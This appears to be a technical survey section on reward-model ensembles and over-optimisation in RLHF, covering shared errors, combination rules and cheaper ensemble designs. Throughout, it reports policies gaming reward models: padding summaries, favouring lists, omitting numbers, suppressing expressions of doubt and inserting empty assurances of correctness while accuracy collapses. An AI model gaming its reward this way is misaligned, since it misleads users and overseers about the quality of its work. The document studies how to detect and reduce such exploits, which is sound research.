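After training against the ensemble, the assistant policy used lists in roughly 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Policies trained against three of the five members reached about the same level. On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied about twice as much text from the post. In the third task, where the reward models scored only whether a summary was faithful to its source, the summaries became shorter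 and no longer included numbers, whichever member supplied the reward.

These exploits probably have different origins. Labellers slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more, so every reward model could learn those preferences from the shared data, and optimisation amplified them. The missing numbers more likely result from the shared objective, because a summary without figures can't contain a wrong one. Lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses.

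Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to the distance between the policy's responses and the reward models' training data. Earlier research had found that the spread of an ensemble's predictions is a good guide to its uncertainty near the boundary between classes, but is too small far from the training data. Optimisation can push the policy into that region, where all the models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

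Suppose two reward models are trained on short summaries. One learns to add 0.9 points for every ten extra words and the other 1.1 points, and both are nearly right for summaries of that length. The policy then adds 100 words that don't help the reader. The models raise its score by 9 and 11 points, so each is wrong by about ten points, but they differ by only two.

### How much error survives averaging

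Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how errors of this kind affect an ensemble. After putting J reward models on a common scale, they write the score that model j gives to response y as

rⱼ(x, y) = u(x, y) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y).

As before, u is the response's true quality, eⱼ is reward model j's error on it, and bⱼ is that model's arbitrary constant for prompt x. The errors average zero over the policy's responses to the prompt because bⱼ includes any average error. The formulas below omit the constants, which don't affect how a model ranks responses to the same prompt.

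Let each model's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two models' errors. (Earlier sections used ρ for Spearman's correlation between scores. Here it is the ordinary Pearson correlation between errors.) The error of the ensemble's average score is the average of the J errors. To find its variance, add up the J variances and the J(J − 1) covariances and divide by J²:

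variance of the mean error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Disagreement on a response is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Its expected value is

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ², each model's error variance. Averaging the models' scores cancels one and leaves the other, and only the one it cancels appears as disagreement between the models.

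The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would average away as much error:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The table applies the three formulas to four models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
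| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, four models reduce error only as much as 1.6 independent ones. More models would help little, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

As the correlation rises, disagreement falls and the ensemble's average becomes less reliable. Low disagreement can also mean that the models are accurate. Four models with independent errors and σ² = 0.1 have an expected disagreement of 0.075, the same as in the last row of the table, but the variance of their mean error is 0.025 instead of 0.925. A developer who sees only the disagreement can't tell which of these two ensembles they have.

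### How selection exploits the remaining error

Best-of-n sampling favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab write K for the number of responses drawn and v for the variance of the mean error. They prove that the ensemble overstates the winning response's quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log K).

The winner's overstatement cannot exceed the largest mean error among the K responses. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the expected value of that largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2 for every positive λ. Setting λ to √(2 log K / v) minimises this expression and proves the bound.

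With 32 draws, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 2.63 for one model, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for infinitely many. Going from one model to four lowers the bound as much as cutting the number of draws from 32 to about nine with one model.

The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the bound. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of draws, with normally distributed errors, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. Real quality often accounts for part of the highest-scoring response's lead, so that response needn't have the largest error.

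Real reward models may break the assumption about large errors. The assumption excludes rare, extreme errors, such as all the models overrating a strange response by ten points, and estimating v from ordinary responses would not reveal them. The bound also doesn't automatically carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy adapts to the models' errors as it trains.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

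Suppose half of a policy's answers to a prompt are lists, and every reward model scores the lists at 0.5 and the other answers at −0.5. The models are right if the lists are one point better, but if both kinds of answer are equally good, every model overrates the lists by 0.5 and underrates the rest by 0.5. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove the same thing in general. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the policy's responses to each prompt. Now imagine a second world in which the true quality of every response is u + h and every model's error is eⱼ − h. Model j's score in that world is

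(u + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = u + bⱼ + eⱼ,

which is the score it gave in the first world. Every average, correlation and measure of disagreement that a developer could compute from the scores is therefore the same in both worlds. The error of the ensemble's average, however, differs by h, and h can be as large as one likes.

Adding more reward models doesn't get around this, because the proof holds for any number of them. The developer needs either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what the shared errors look like. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the scores of several language-model judges mix true quality with shared influences such as verbosity and style, and tries to separate the two. The result depends on whether the assumed structure is correct, which the scores can't fully confirm.

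### Measuring shared errors with outside checks

Estimating ρ requires the true quality u of each response, and researchers usually substitute a stronger reward model's score. If that score is u + η, where η is the stronger model's error, then the measured error of model j is eⱼ − η. Every model's measured error includes the same η, which is indistinguishable from an error the models share.

Errors in the outside check can make reward models' errors look much more correlated than they are. If four models have independent errors of variance 1, and the outside check's error also has variance 1, each measured error has a variance of 2 and any two measured errors have a covariance of 1. Their correlation therefore appears to be 0.5 instead of 0, and the effective number of models appears to be 1.6 instead of 4.

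Two outside checks can remove the distortion if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. The researcher measures the models' errors against each check separately and computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The checks' errors average out, leaving only the covariance of the models' own errors. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. Their estimate was 1.626 with one very noisy check and 0.623 with two.

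Their audit of real reward models checked a four-model ensemble against a single outside reward model based on Llama. The ensemble contained two DeBERTa models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. It scored responses from two small policies, one of them a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts. The effective number of models was 1.56 for one policy and 1.49 for the other. Pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective number of only 1.09 to 1.16, so the second model in a pair added very little. Errors in the Llama-based model may have made all these figures too low.

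Afrin and Shihab examined how well two outside reward models agree, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both scored eight responses that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy gave to each prompt. On grade-school mathematics problems, the two models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42. When at least one of the eight answers was correct, the Llama model ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the Mistral model did so 66% of the time.

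On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21. If both checks tracked quality and their errors were unrelated, the correlation would be positive, so at least one of those conditions failed. An effective number of models for open-ended prompts would therefore depend heavily on which check the researcher chose.

Afrin and Shihab had an exact check of the mathematics answers, but 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful statistical guarantee on the ensemble's error. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically about 0.02, and they calculate that they would have needed around 100,000 pairs. Such a guarantee needs far more data than an ordinary estimate, so a smaller sample can still show whether two models often make the same mistakes.

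### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten public reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models have about 256,000 tokens and the Llama-based ones about 128,000.

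Kendall's correlation between the models' rankings was positive for every pair but varied widely. Christian and colleagues tried to predict the correlation from the models' size, developer, base model (the language model each was built on) and position on the RewardBench leaderboard. Closeness on the leaderboard was by far the best predictor, and a shared base model added a little. Together they explained 80% of the variation. With only ten models, this result alone is weak evidence about the effect of base models.

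The study also found errors that many of the models shared. On a prompt for the greatest thing ever, more frequent words tended to score higher, although a word's frequency is irrelevant to the question. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models, and in eight on a prompt for the worst thing ever. They suspect that the effect comes from the pretrained models, which learned to give common words a high probability. Some reward models also placed names of minority groups among the worst answers. The researchers suggest that this comes from preference data, because such names often occur in the rejected responses of harmlessness datasets.

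In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the base model directly. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as freedom and success, and with "communion", such as love and family. Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave these words before reward-model training.

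The researchers then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. In runs with a different dataset, the gap largely disappeared after training on about 100,000 pairs.

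That threshold may not hold for other models. Qwen-based reward models still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed by a large margin, although other researchers had trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's biases as well.

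The experiments show that the base model determines some of a reward model's behaviour that the preference data leaves open. Two Llama-based reward models are therefore likely to inherit the same tendencies, which comparing them would not reveal. One-word answers are a narrow test, however, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is hardly an error.

### Biases that survive a change of base model

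Choosing a different base model doesn't remove every shared error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three came from the same Skywork training process but had different base models: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The other two were an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI and the DeBERTa model from earlier sections.

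In one study, researchers took questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the responses. When both responses were wrong, a good reward model should prefer the one that expresses doubt, but all five models tested preferred the confident one. Adding the phrase to correct responses also lowered the models' accuracy at picking them over incorrect ones by an average of 22.6%.

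All five models also had a length bias, but its direction varied. Fein and colleagues generated three answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models chose it less often, probably because their developers overcorrected when selecting training data to discourage long answers.

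If a policy padded its answers to score higher on the DeBERTa model, the comparison would expose the padding, because the policy would gain less, or even lose, on one of these newer models. But a policy that stopped admitting doubt could gain on all five, which would make the change look like an improvement. The bias against doubt isn't universal, since the Llama proxy in Wang and colleagues' experiment came to favour answers that deflected the question. It is common enough, though, that changing the base model and the developer may not remove it.

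### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges in a varied panel are. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, were general language models from seven companies, not trained reward models. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

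The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges provided 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task closer to a reward model's work, the nine judges provided 2.0 effective votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Differences in item difficulty, which make any judges' errors coincide, explained only 6.8% of this shortfall, or 13.5% when items were grouped more finely by difficulty.

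All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Counting these cases directly is useful because, as Afrin and Shihab note, correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and every pair has uncorrelated errors, all three may be wrong together on a quarter of the items or on none.

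The panel was still more accurate when it was unanimous. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), while the panel was right on about 63% of the other 681. A developer therefore has reason to trust a unanimous verdict more than a split one, but not with anything close to the 99.99% confidence that nine independent judges would warrant. Nobody had optimised these items to win the judges' approval. But a policy rewarded for unanimous approval would learn to produce more cases like the 29 in which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

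Some of those errors may be reasonable answers to items that divide people. Kohli drew equal numbers of items on which the 100 people agreed closely, moderately and poorly. When people split almost evenly, nine judges who side with the minority all count as making the same mistake. This resembles the problem of a noisy outside check, and it may make the effective number somewhat too low.

### Choosing a more independent check

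A held-out check can differ from the proxy in pretraining, preference data, objective or kind of check. Each difference can expose some shared errors but not others.

| What differs from the proxy | Shared errors it can expose | What it can leave hidden or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | tastes inherited from the base model, such as Llama's for agency words | biases common to many base models, such as the one against admitting doubt |
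| Preference data | habits of one group of labellers, such as a taste for longer summaries | tastes that most labellers share |
| Objective | exploits that satisfy a narrow goal, such as leaving numbers out of a summary | the models may disagree when nothing is wrong |
| Kind of check | errors common to learned models, such as rewarding a fluent but wrong proof | anything the check doesn't measure |

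Pretraining with different random seeds reduces shared errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues showed, but the ensemble that learned to reward lists already had this variety. Using base models from different families adds more. For preference data, the developer should trace the labels to their original source, because two datasets with different names may both contain ratings from GPT-4.

Where the task allows it, using a different kind of check is the most reliable way to avoid shared errors. An exact checker for code or mathematics gives no extra credit for lists or confident wording. It can make other errors, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, but a reward model is unlikely to make the same ones. Afrin and Shihab therefore consider a pair of outside checks most credible when one is an exact checker and the other a held-out judge.

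Developers have to balance a held-out model's independence from the proxy against its accuracy. In an invented example, a developer has 200 pairs of responses with trusted verdicts on which response is better. The proxy chooses the worse response in 40 of the pairs, and the developer is considering two held-out models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs it gets wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Pairs that it and the proxy both get wrong | 24 | 15 |
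| Correlation between its errors and the proxy's | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Proxy errors it exposes by disagreeing | 16 | 25 |
| Disagreements in which the proxy was right | 16 | 45 |

Model A is more accurate, but it repeats 24 of the proxy's 40 errors. Model B exposes more of those errors, but the developer has to read 70 disputed pairs instead of 32, and most of the 70 are false alarms. B is the better choice if missing an exploit would have serious consequences and people have time to read the pairs. If they have less time, A is better because a higher proportion of its disputed pairs are real errors.

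The pairs for this test should come from the optimised policy, because a low correlation measured on ordinary responses can give false reassurance.

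## Combining several reward models into one score

A developer with several reward models can combine some of them into an ensemble, which gives the policy a single score to optimise, and hold out the rest. The combined score then becomes the proxy, so the ensemble's members can no longer serve as held-out checks. As the previous section explained, errors that all the members share carry over into the combined score. The rule for combining scores matters only for errors that the members don't all share.

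### Rules for combining scores

Suppose J reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_J, all on a common scale. Let m be the mean of these scores and s² their variance, which measures disagreement, as in the previous section. Researchers have mostly used five rules for combining the scores.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | m |
| Median | the middle score |
| Minimum | the lowest score |
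| Mean minus standard deviation | m − k × s |
| Mean minus variance | m − λ × s² |

The developer chooses k and λ, which set how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The next table applies the rules to the invented example with four responses.

| Response | z on A | z on B | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
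| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Response 4 scores highest under model A alone, and response 3 has the highest mean. Response 1, on which the two models' scores agree, has both the highest minimum and the highest mean minus half the variance. (With only two models, the median is the same as the mean, and the mean minus one standard deviation is the same as the minimum.) Response 1 wins under the variance rule by only 0.03, and response 3 would have won with any λ below 0.44.

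### What each rule assumes and costs

The mean works best when the models' errors are similar in size and in different directions, but it gives weak protection against one badly wrong model. If one model in an ensemble of five overrates a response by ten points, the mean rises by two, and a policy can still gain reward from that error. The median is too high only if at least three of the five scores are, and the minimum only if all five are.

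Taking the minimum also means that a good response gets a low combined score if a single model wrongly gives it a low score. The minimum is noisier than the mean, too. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the error of the combined score has a variance of 0.20 under the mean, 0.29 under the median and 0.45 under the minimum. In this case, taking the minimum of five models removes only about as much noise as averaging two. The minimum is worth the extra noise when large overestimates by single models are common enough to matter.

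Subtracting the variance limits what a policy can gain from one model. If model j's score rises slightly, the mean rises by 1/J of the increase and the variance by 2(rⱼ − m)/J of it. The combined score therefore changes by

(1 − 2λ(rⱼ − m)) / J

for each point that model j adds. This is negative once model j's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ = 0.5 the limit is one point. In the example, A's score for response 4 is already two points above the mean, so raising it further would lower the combined score. One drawback is that λ depends on the units. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The standard deviation only doubles, so k doesn't need adjusting.

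All the cautious rules penalise good responses when the models disagree about them. Response 3 might be as good as A's score of 2 suggests, with B's score too low. Choosing response 1 would then give the user a response one standard deviation worse. If B's score is accurate, response 1 is the better choice.

The problem is worse when the members measure different qualities. Suppose one model measures helpfulness and another harmlessness, and a user makes a dangerous request. A refusal scores −2 and 2, a full answer scores 2 and −2, and a vague, evasive answer scores −0.5 on both. The evasive answer has the highest minimum score, although it has the lowest mean. Members of an ensemble should therefore measure the same quality.

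### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the mean minus variance as ways to combine scores. They copied Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Because people often disagree on a quarter of such pairs, the researchers made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed.

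The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same labels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial output layer and the order of the training data. These small differences still affected over-optimisation. In one group of five 44-million-parameter models, the one with the worst validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while some with better losses did.

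Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance rule) raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75%, and only the mean over-optimised.

A reader comparing responses would see a smaller difference than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' selections higher than a single model's on only about 58% of prompts.

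In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back real improvement. In a longer test with noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores were still stable after 10,000 steps.

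Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed about the policy's responses during training. With noisy labels, disagreement grew to roughly 2.5 times its initial level when they trained the policy on the mean score, but to only about 1.2 times when they subtracted a tenth of the variance from the mean. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some of the reward models overrated, and the variance penalty largely prevented this.

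The KL and disagreement penalties complement each other because each can catch cases that the other misses. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that the KL penalty can be weak or even negative for a poor response. If a response has a probability of 2% under the starting policy and 1% under the current one, its KL term is log(0.01/0.02), or −0.69, so the penalty becomes a small bonus, however badly the reward model overrates the response. Disagreement between reward models may expose that error, but it is least reliable for responses far from their training data, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from producing such responses.

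A higher gold score didn't guarantee a true answer. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance rule avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data, using the T5 reward models described earlier. Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning. All the reward models in the ensembles have 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts on which the best-of-n response beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. The value of n was 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant answers.

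| Task and type of ensemble | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Summaries, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Assistant answers, different pretraining | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Assistant answers, different fine-tuning | 80.5% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% |

The average single model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant answers. Every ensemble beat it, and the mean was the best rule in all of these comparisons. On summaries, varying the pretraining helped more than the choice of rule. The cautious rules, which are the minimum and the standard-deviation rule, were slightly ahead only with weaker reward models. At 220 million parameters, ensembles with different pretraining reached 73.1% on summaries with the standard-deviation rule, 72.7% with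 the minimum and 72.1% with the mean.

In reinforcement learning, a weaker KL penalty lets the policy optimise the proxy's score further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty strength. The next table shows the larger T5 model's average score for the policies' summaries. The ensembles combine their members' scores by taking the mean.

| Source of the reward | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.03 | KL penalty 0.01 |
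|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, 770 million parameters | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Single model, 220 million parameters | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

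With the 770-million-parameter reward models, the weakest penalty led to over-optimisation against the single models and the ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but quality was still rising with the ensemble whose members had different pretraining. With the 220-million-parameter models, even that ensemble only reduced the drop in quality. Ensembles also helped little when summaries were rewarded only for being faithful, probably because every member rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less.

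### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious rules for combining scores practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce reward hacking. The choice of ensemble members can't explain this difference, because Eisenstein and colleagues used more diverse members, which should have made their ensembles harder to exploit.

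The labels probably explain part of it. Coste and colleagues added noise by reversing labels at random, which doesn't push all the members towards the same wrong preference. Human labellers have consistent tastes, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, which every member can learn. The synthetic design also hides some exploits, because it treats the gold model's score as true quality. If the gold model overrated padded answers, a policy that padded its answers would appear to be improving.

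Policy training also differed between the studies. Coste and colleagues recorded KL divergence and gold reward at successive points in one run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, and they object that a policy measured partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at that KL divergence. The stable run of 10,000 steps partly answers this objection, but only for one proxy size and one penalty strength.

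Finally, the studies looked for different failures. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold score and printed a few sample answers. Eisenstein and colleagues read the policies' outputs and counted lists, copied text and missing numbers, and so found the exploits that survived in their ensembles. An average score could have missed all of these exploits. The result from Eisenstein and colleagues is the better guide for a developer who trains on human preferences, because it reflects consistent human tastes, which random label noise leaves out.

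The studies also disagree about the mean, which failed in one and usually did best in the other. Random label noise and very small reward models both make individual models erratic, which gives a penalty on disagreement more to correct. But size isn't the whole explanation, because Coste and colleagues' variance rule still did better than the mean in reinforcement learning with noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter proxies. It won 63.1% of comparisons with single-model policies, while the mean won 56.2%.

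### Cheaper ensembles

Running several reward models takes more compute than running one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters took about four hours to train, compared with one hour for a single model, and took 4.04 times as long to score a batch of responses. Several designs need less compute because they share parts between the models or merge them into one, but they lose some diversity.

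| Design | What differs between members | Cost of scoring with J members | Can it measure disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full models, different pretraining | all the weights | J models | yes |
| Full models, different fine-tuning | changes made in fine-tuning | J models | yes |
| Low-rank adapters | small additions to shared weights | up to J passes through one stored model | yes |
| Several heads | only the output layer | about one model | yes |
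| Weight averaging | fine-tuning, before the merge | one model | no |
| Merged experts | some internal layers, before the merge | one model | no |

**Weight averaging.** Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the reward models themselves instead of their scores. The developer starts from one pretrained model and fine-tunes several copies of it on the preference data, each with different training settings. The weights of the merged model are then

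θ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M) / M,

where θᵢ is the full list of copy i's weights. The merged model scores each response once.

Averaging the weights of two reward models would give exactly the average of their scores if each model were a weighted sum of features, but with neural networks it can destroy what both models learned. For example, suppose a toy model multiplies its input x by two weights in turn. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both turn x into 2x, but their average is (0, 0), which turns every input into zero. According to slides on the method from Google DeepMind, averaging works when the models share a pretrained starting point, because fine-tuning leaves their weights close enough in structure to combine.

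This condition rules out members with different pretraining, which were the most useful kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The merged model also produces only one score, so the developer can't take a minimum or penalise disagreement during training. Keeping the separate copies for occasional checks would recover the individual scores but take extra compute.

**Low-rank adapters.** Zhai and colleagues keep one pretrained model frozen and give each ensemble member a small set of additional weights. If W is one of the frozen weight matrices, then member n uses

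W + BₙAₙ,

where Aₙ has few rows and Bₙ has few columns. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight rows in Aₙ and eight columns in Bₙ, an adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Training begins with random values in Aₙ and zeros in Bₙ, so all the members start out identical to the frozen model. Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapters stayed too alike to give useful estimates of uncertainty. They therefore stacked all the Aₙ matrices into one tall matrix A and added a term to the training objective that rewards a high value of

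(sum of A's singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares).

The singular values measure how much A stretches vectors in each of its independent directions. Suppose two members each have a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1, and the ratio rises to √2, about 1.41. So the term pushes the members to respond to different features of the text.

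Zhai and colleagues combine reward models that share one frozen pretrained model but have different adapter weights. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the mean of their scores minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They tested this on Reddit summaries with 350-million-parameter reward models and a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and on assistant answers with 7-billion-parameter reward models and a policy of the same size. They report that the penalty was key to limiting over-optimisation. But different adapter weights don't guarantee different errors, since two reward models can respond to different features and still overrate the same response. All the reward models also share any mistakes the frozen model learned in pretraining.

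*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three output layers, called heads, on one shared backbone with three complete reward models and with a single one. The proxy reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. After 15 epochs of PPO, the heads and the three complete models reached similar gold scores, and both avoided the decline seen with a single model. The heads needed only one epoch of reward-model training, while each complete model had three.

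This is a good result for a method that takes so little compute, but the heads, like ArmoRM's 19 outputs, all depend on one backbone and share its errors. The three complete models also came from a single pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show how the heads would perform against an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

**Merged experts.** UMM-RM gets its diversity from within a single model. Fu and Xue start with a fine-tuned language model and make eight copies, called experts, of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. One shared expert is always active and contributes 75% of each layer's output. For each token, a small network called a router picks two, four or six of the other seven experts to supply the remaining 25%. After training on preference pairs, they merge the eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average. The shared expert keeps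 its 75% weight, and the rest is divided among the other seven using 1,000 of the training pairs. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring takes no longer.

In tests with 1.1-billion-parameter models, the gold score still fell after its peak, though it stayed well above the level reached with an ordinary reward model. The versions trained with four or six active experts generally had higher gold scores than four-model ensembles and a model made by averaging the weights of three. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

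The advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1 nano as a separate judge. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on an ensemble's mean score and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Both versions beat the policies trained with the minimum and variance rules by wider margins. This is indirect evidence that the mean was the strongest of the three ensemble rules here.

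Merging the experts may also remove some protection against over-optimisation. With six active experts, the unmerged model's gold score generally kept rising during training, while the merged model's score reached a higher peak and then declined. All eight experts start as copies of the same layers, and one supplies three quarters of the merged weights, so the final model can hardly be as diverse as a set of separate reward models.

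### Recent tests of combined scores

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models on grade-school mathematics, where an exact checker could mark the answers. A policy with 360 million parameters generated 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Only about 3% of the answers were correct, but 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer.

| Rule | Problems on which it picked a correct answer |
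|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

Three rules beat the mean by one problem, a difference well within chance. Covariance weighting gives less weight to models whose errors repeat those of others. If two of three equally accurate models always make identical errors and the third is independent, the best weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If each model's error variance is 1, these weights reduce the variance of the combined error to 0.50, from 0.56 under the mean. Estimating covariance weights requires trusted answers, and in this test the weights did not clearly improve quality.

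Averaging all five reward models raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points over the average for single models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality. The mean overstated quality less than every other rule except covariance weighting, which was about equal. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the minimum was noisier than the mean. With so few correct answers and only one small policy, the test can't rule out modest differences between the rules on other tasks.

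This experiment only selected among existing answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a combined score for much longer. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved grade-school math problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, given the solution, would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" With the policy acting as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers. But when training continued, the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

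The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again learned to produce stock phrases that most of the evaluators treated as signs of a correct solution.

Averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.16. If all four give it 0.75, the reward is −0.29, although the average probability is almost the same. A solution that even one evaluator firmly rejected would have earned a poor reward. The collapse suggests that the evaluators shared a weakness, which a stricter rule for combining them would probably not have fixed.

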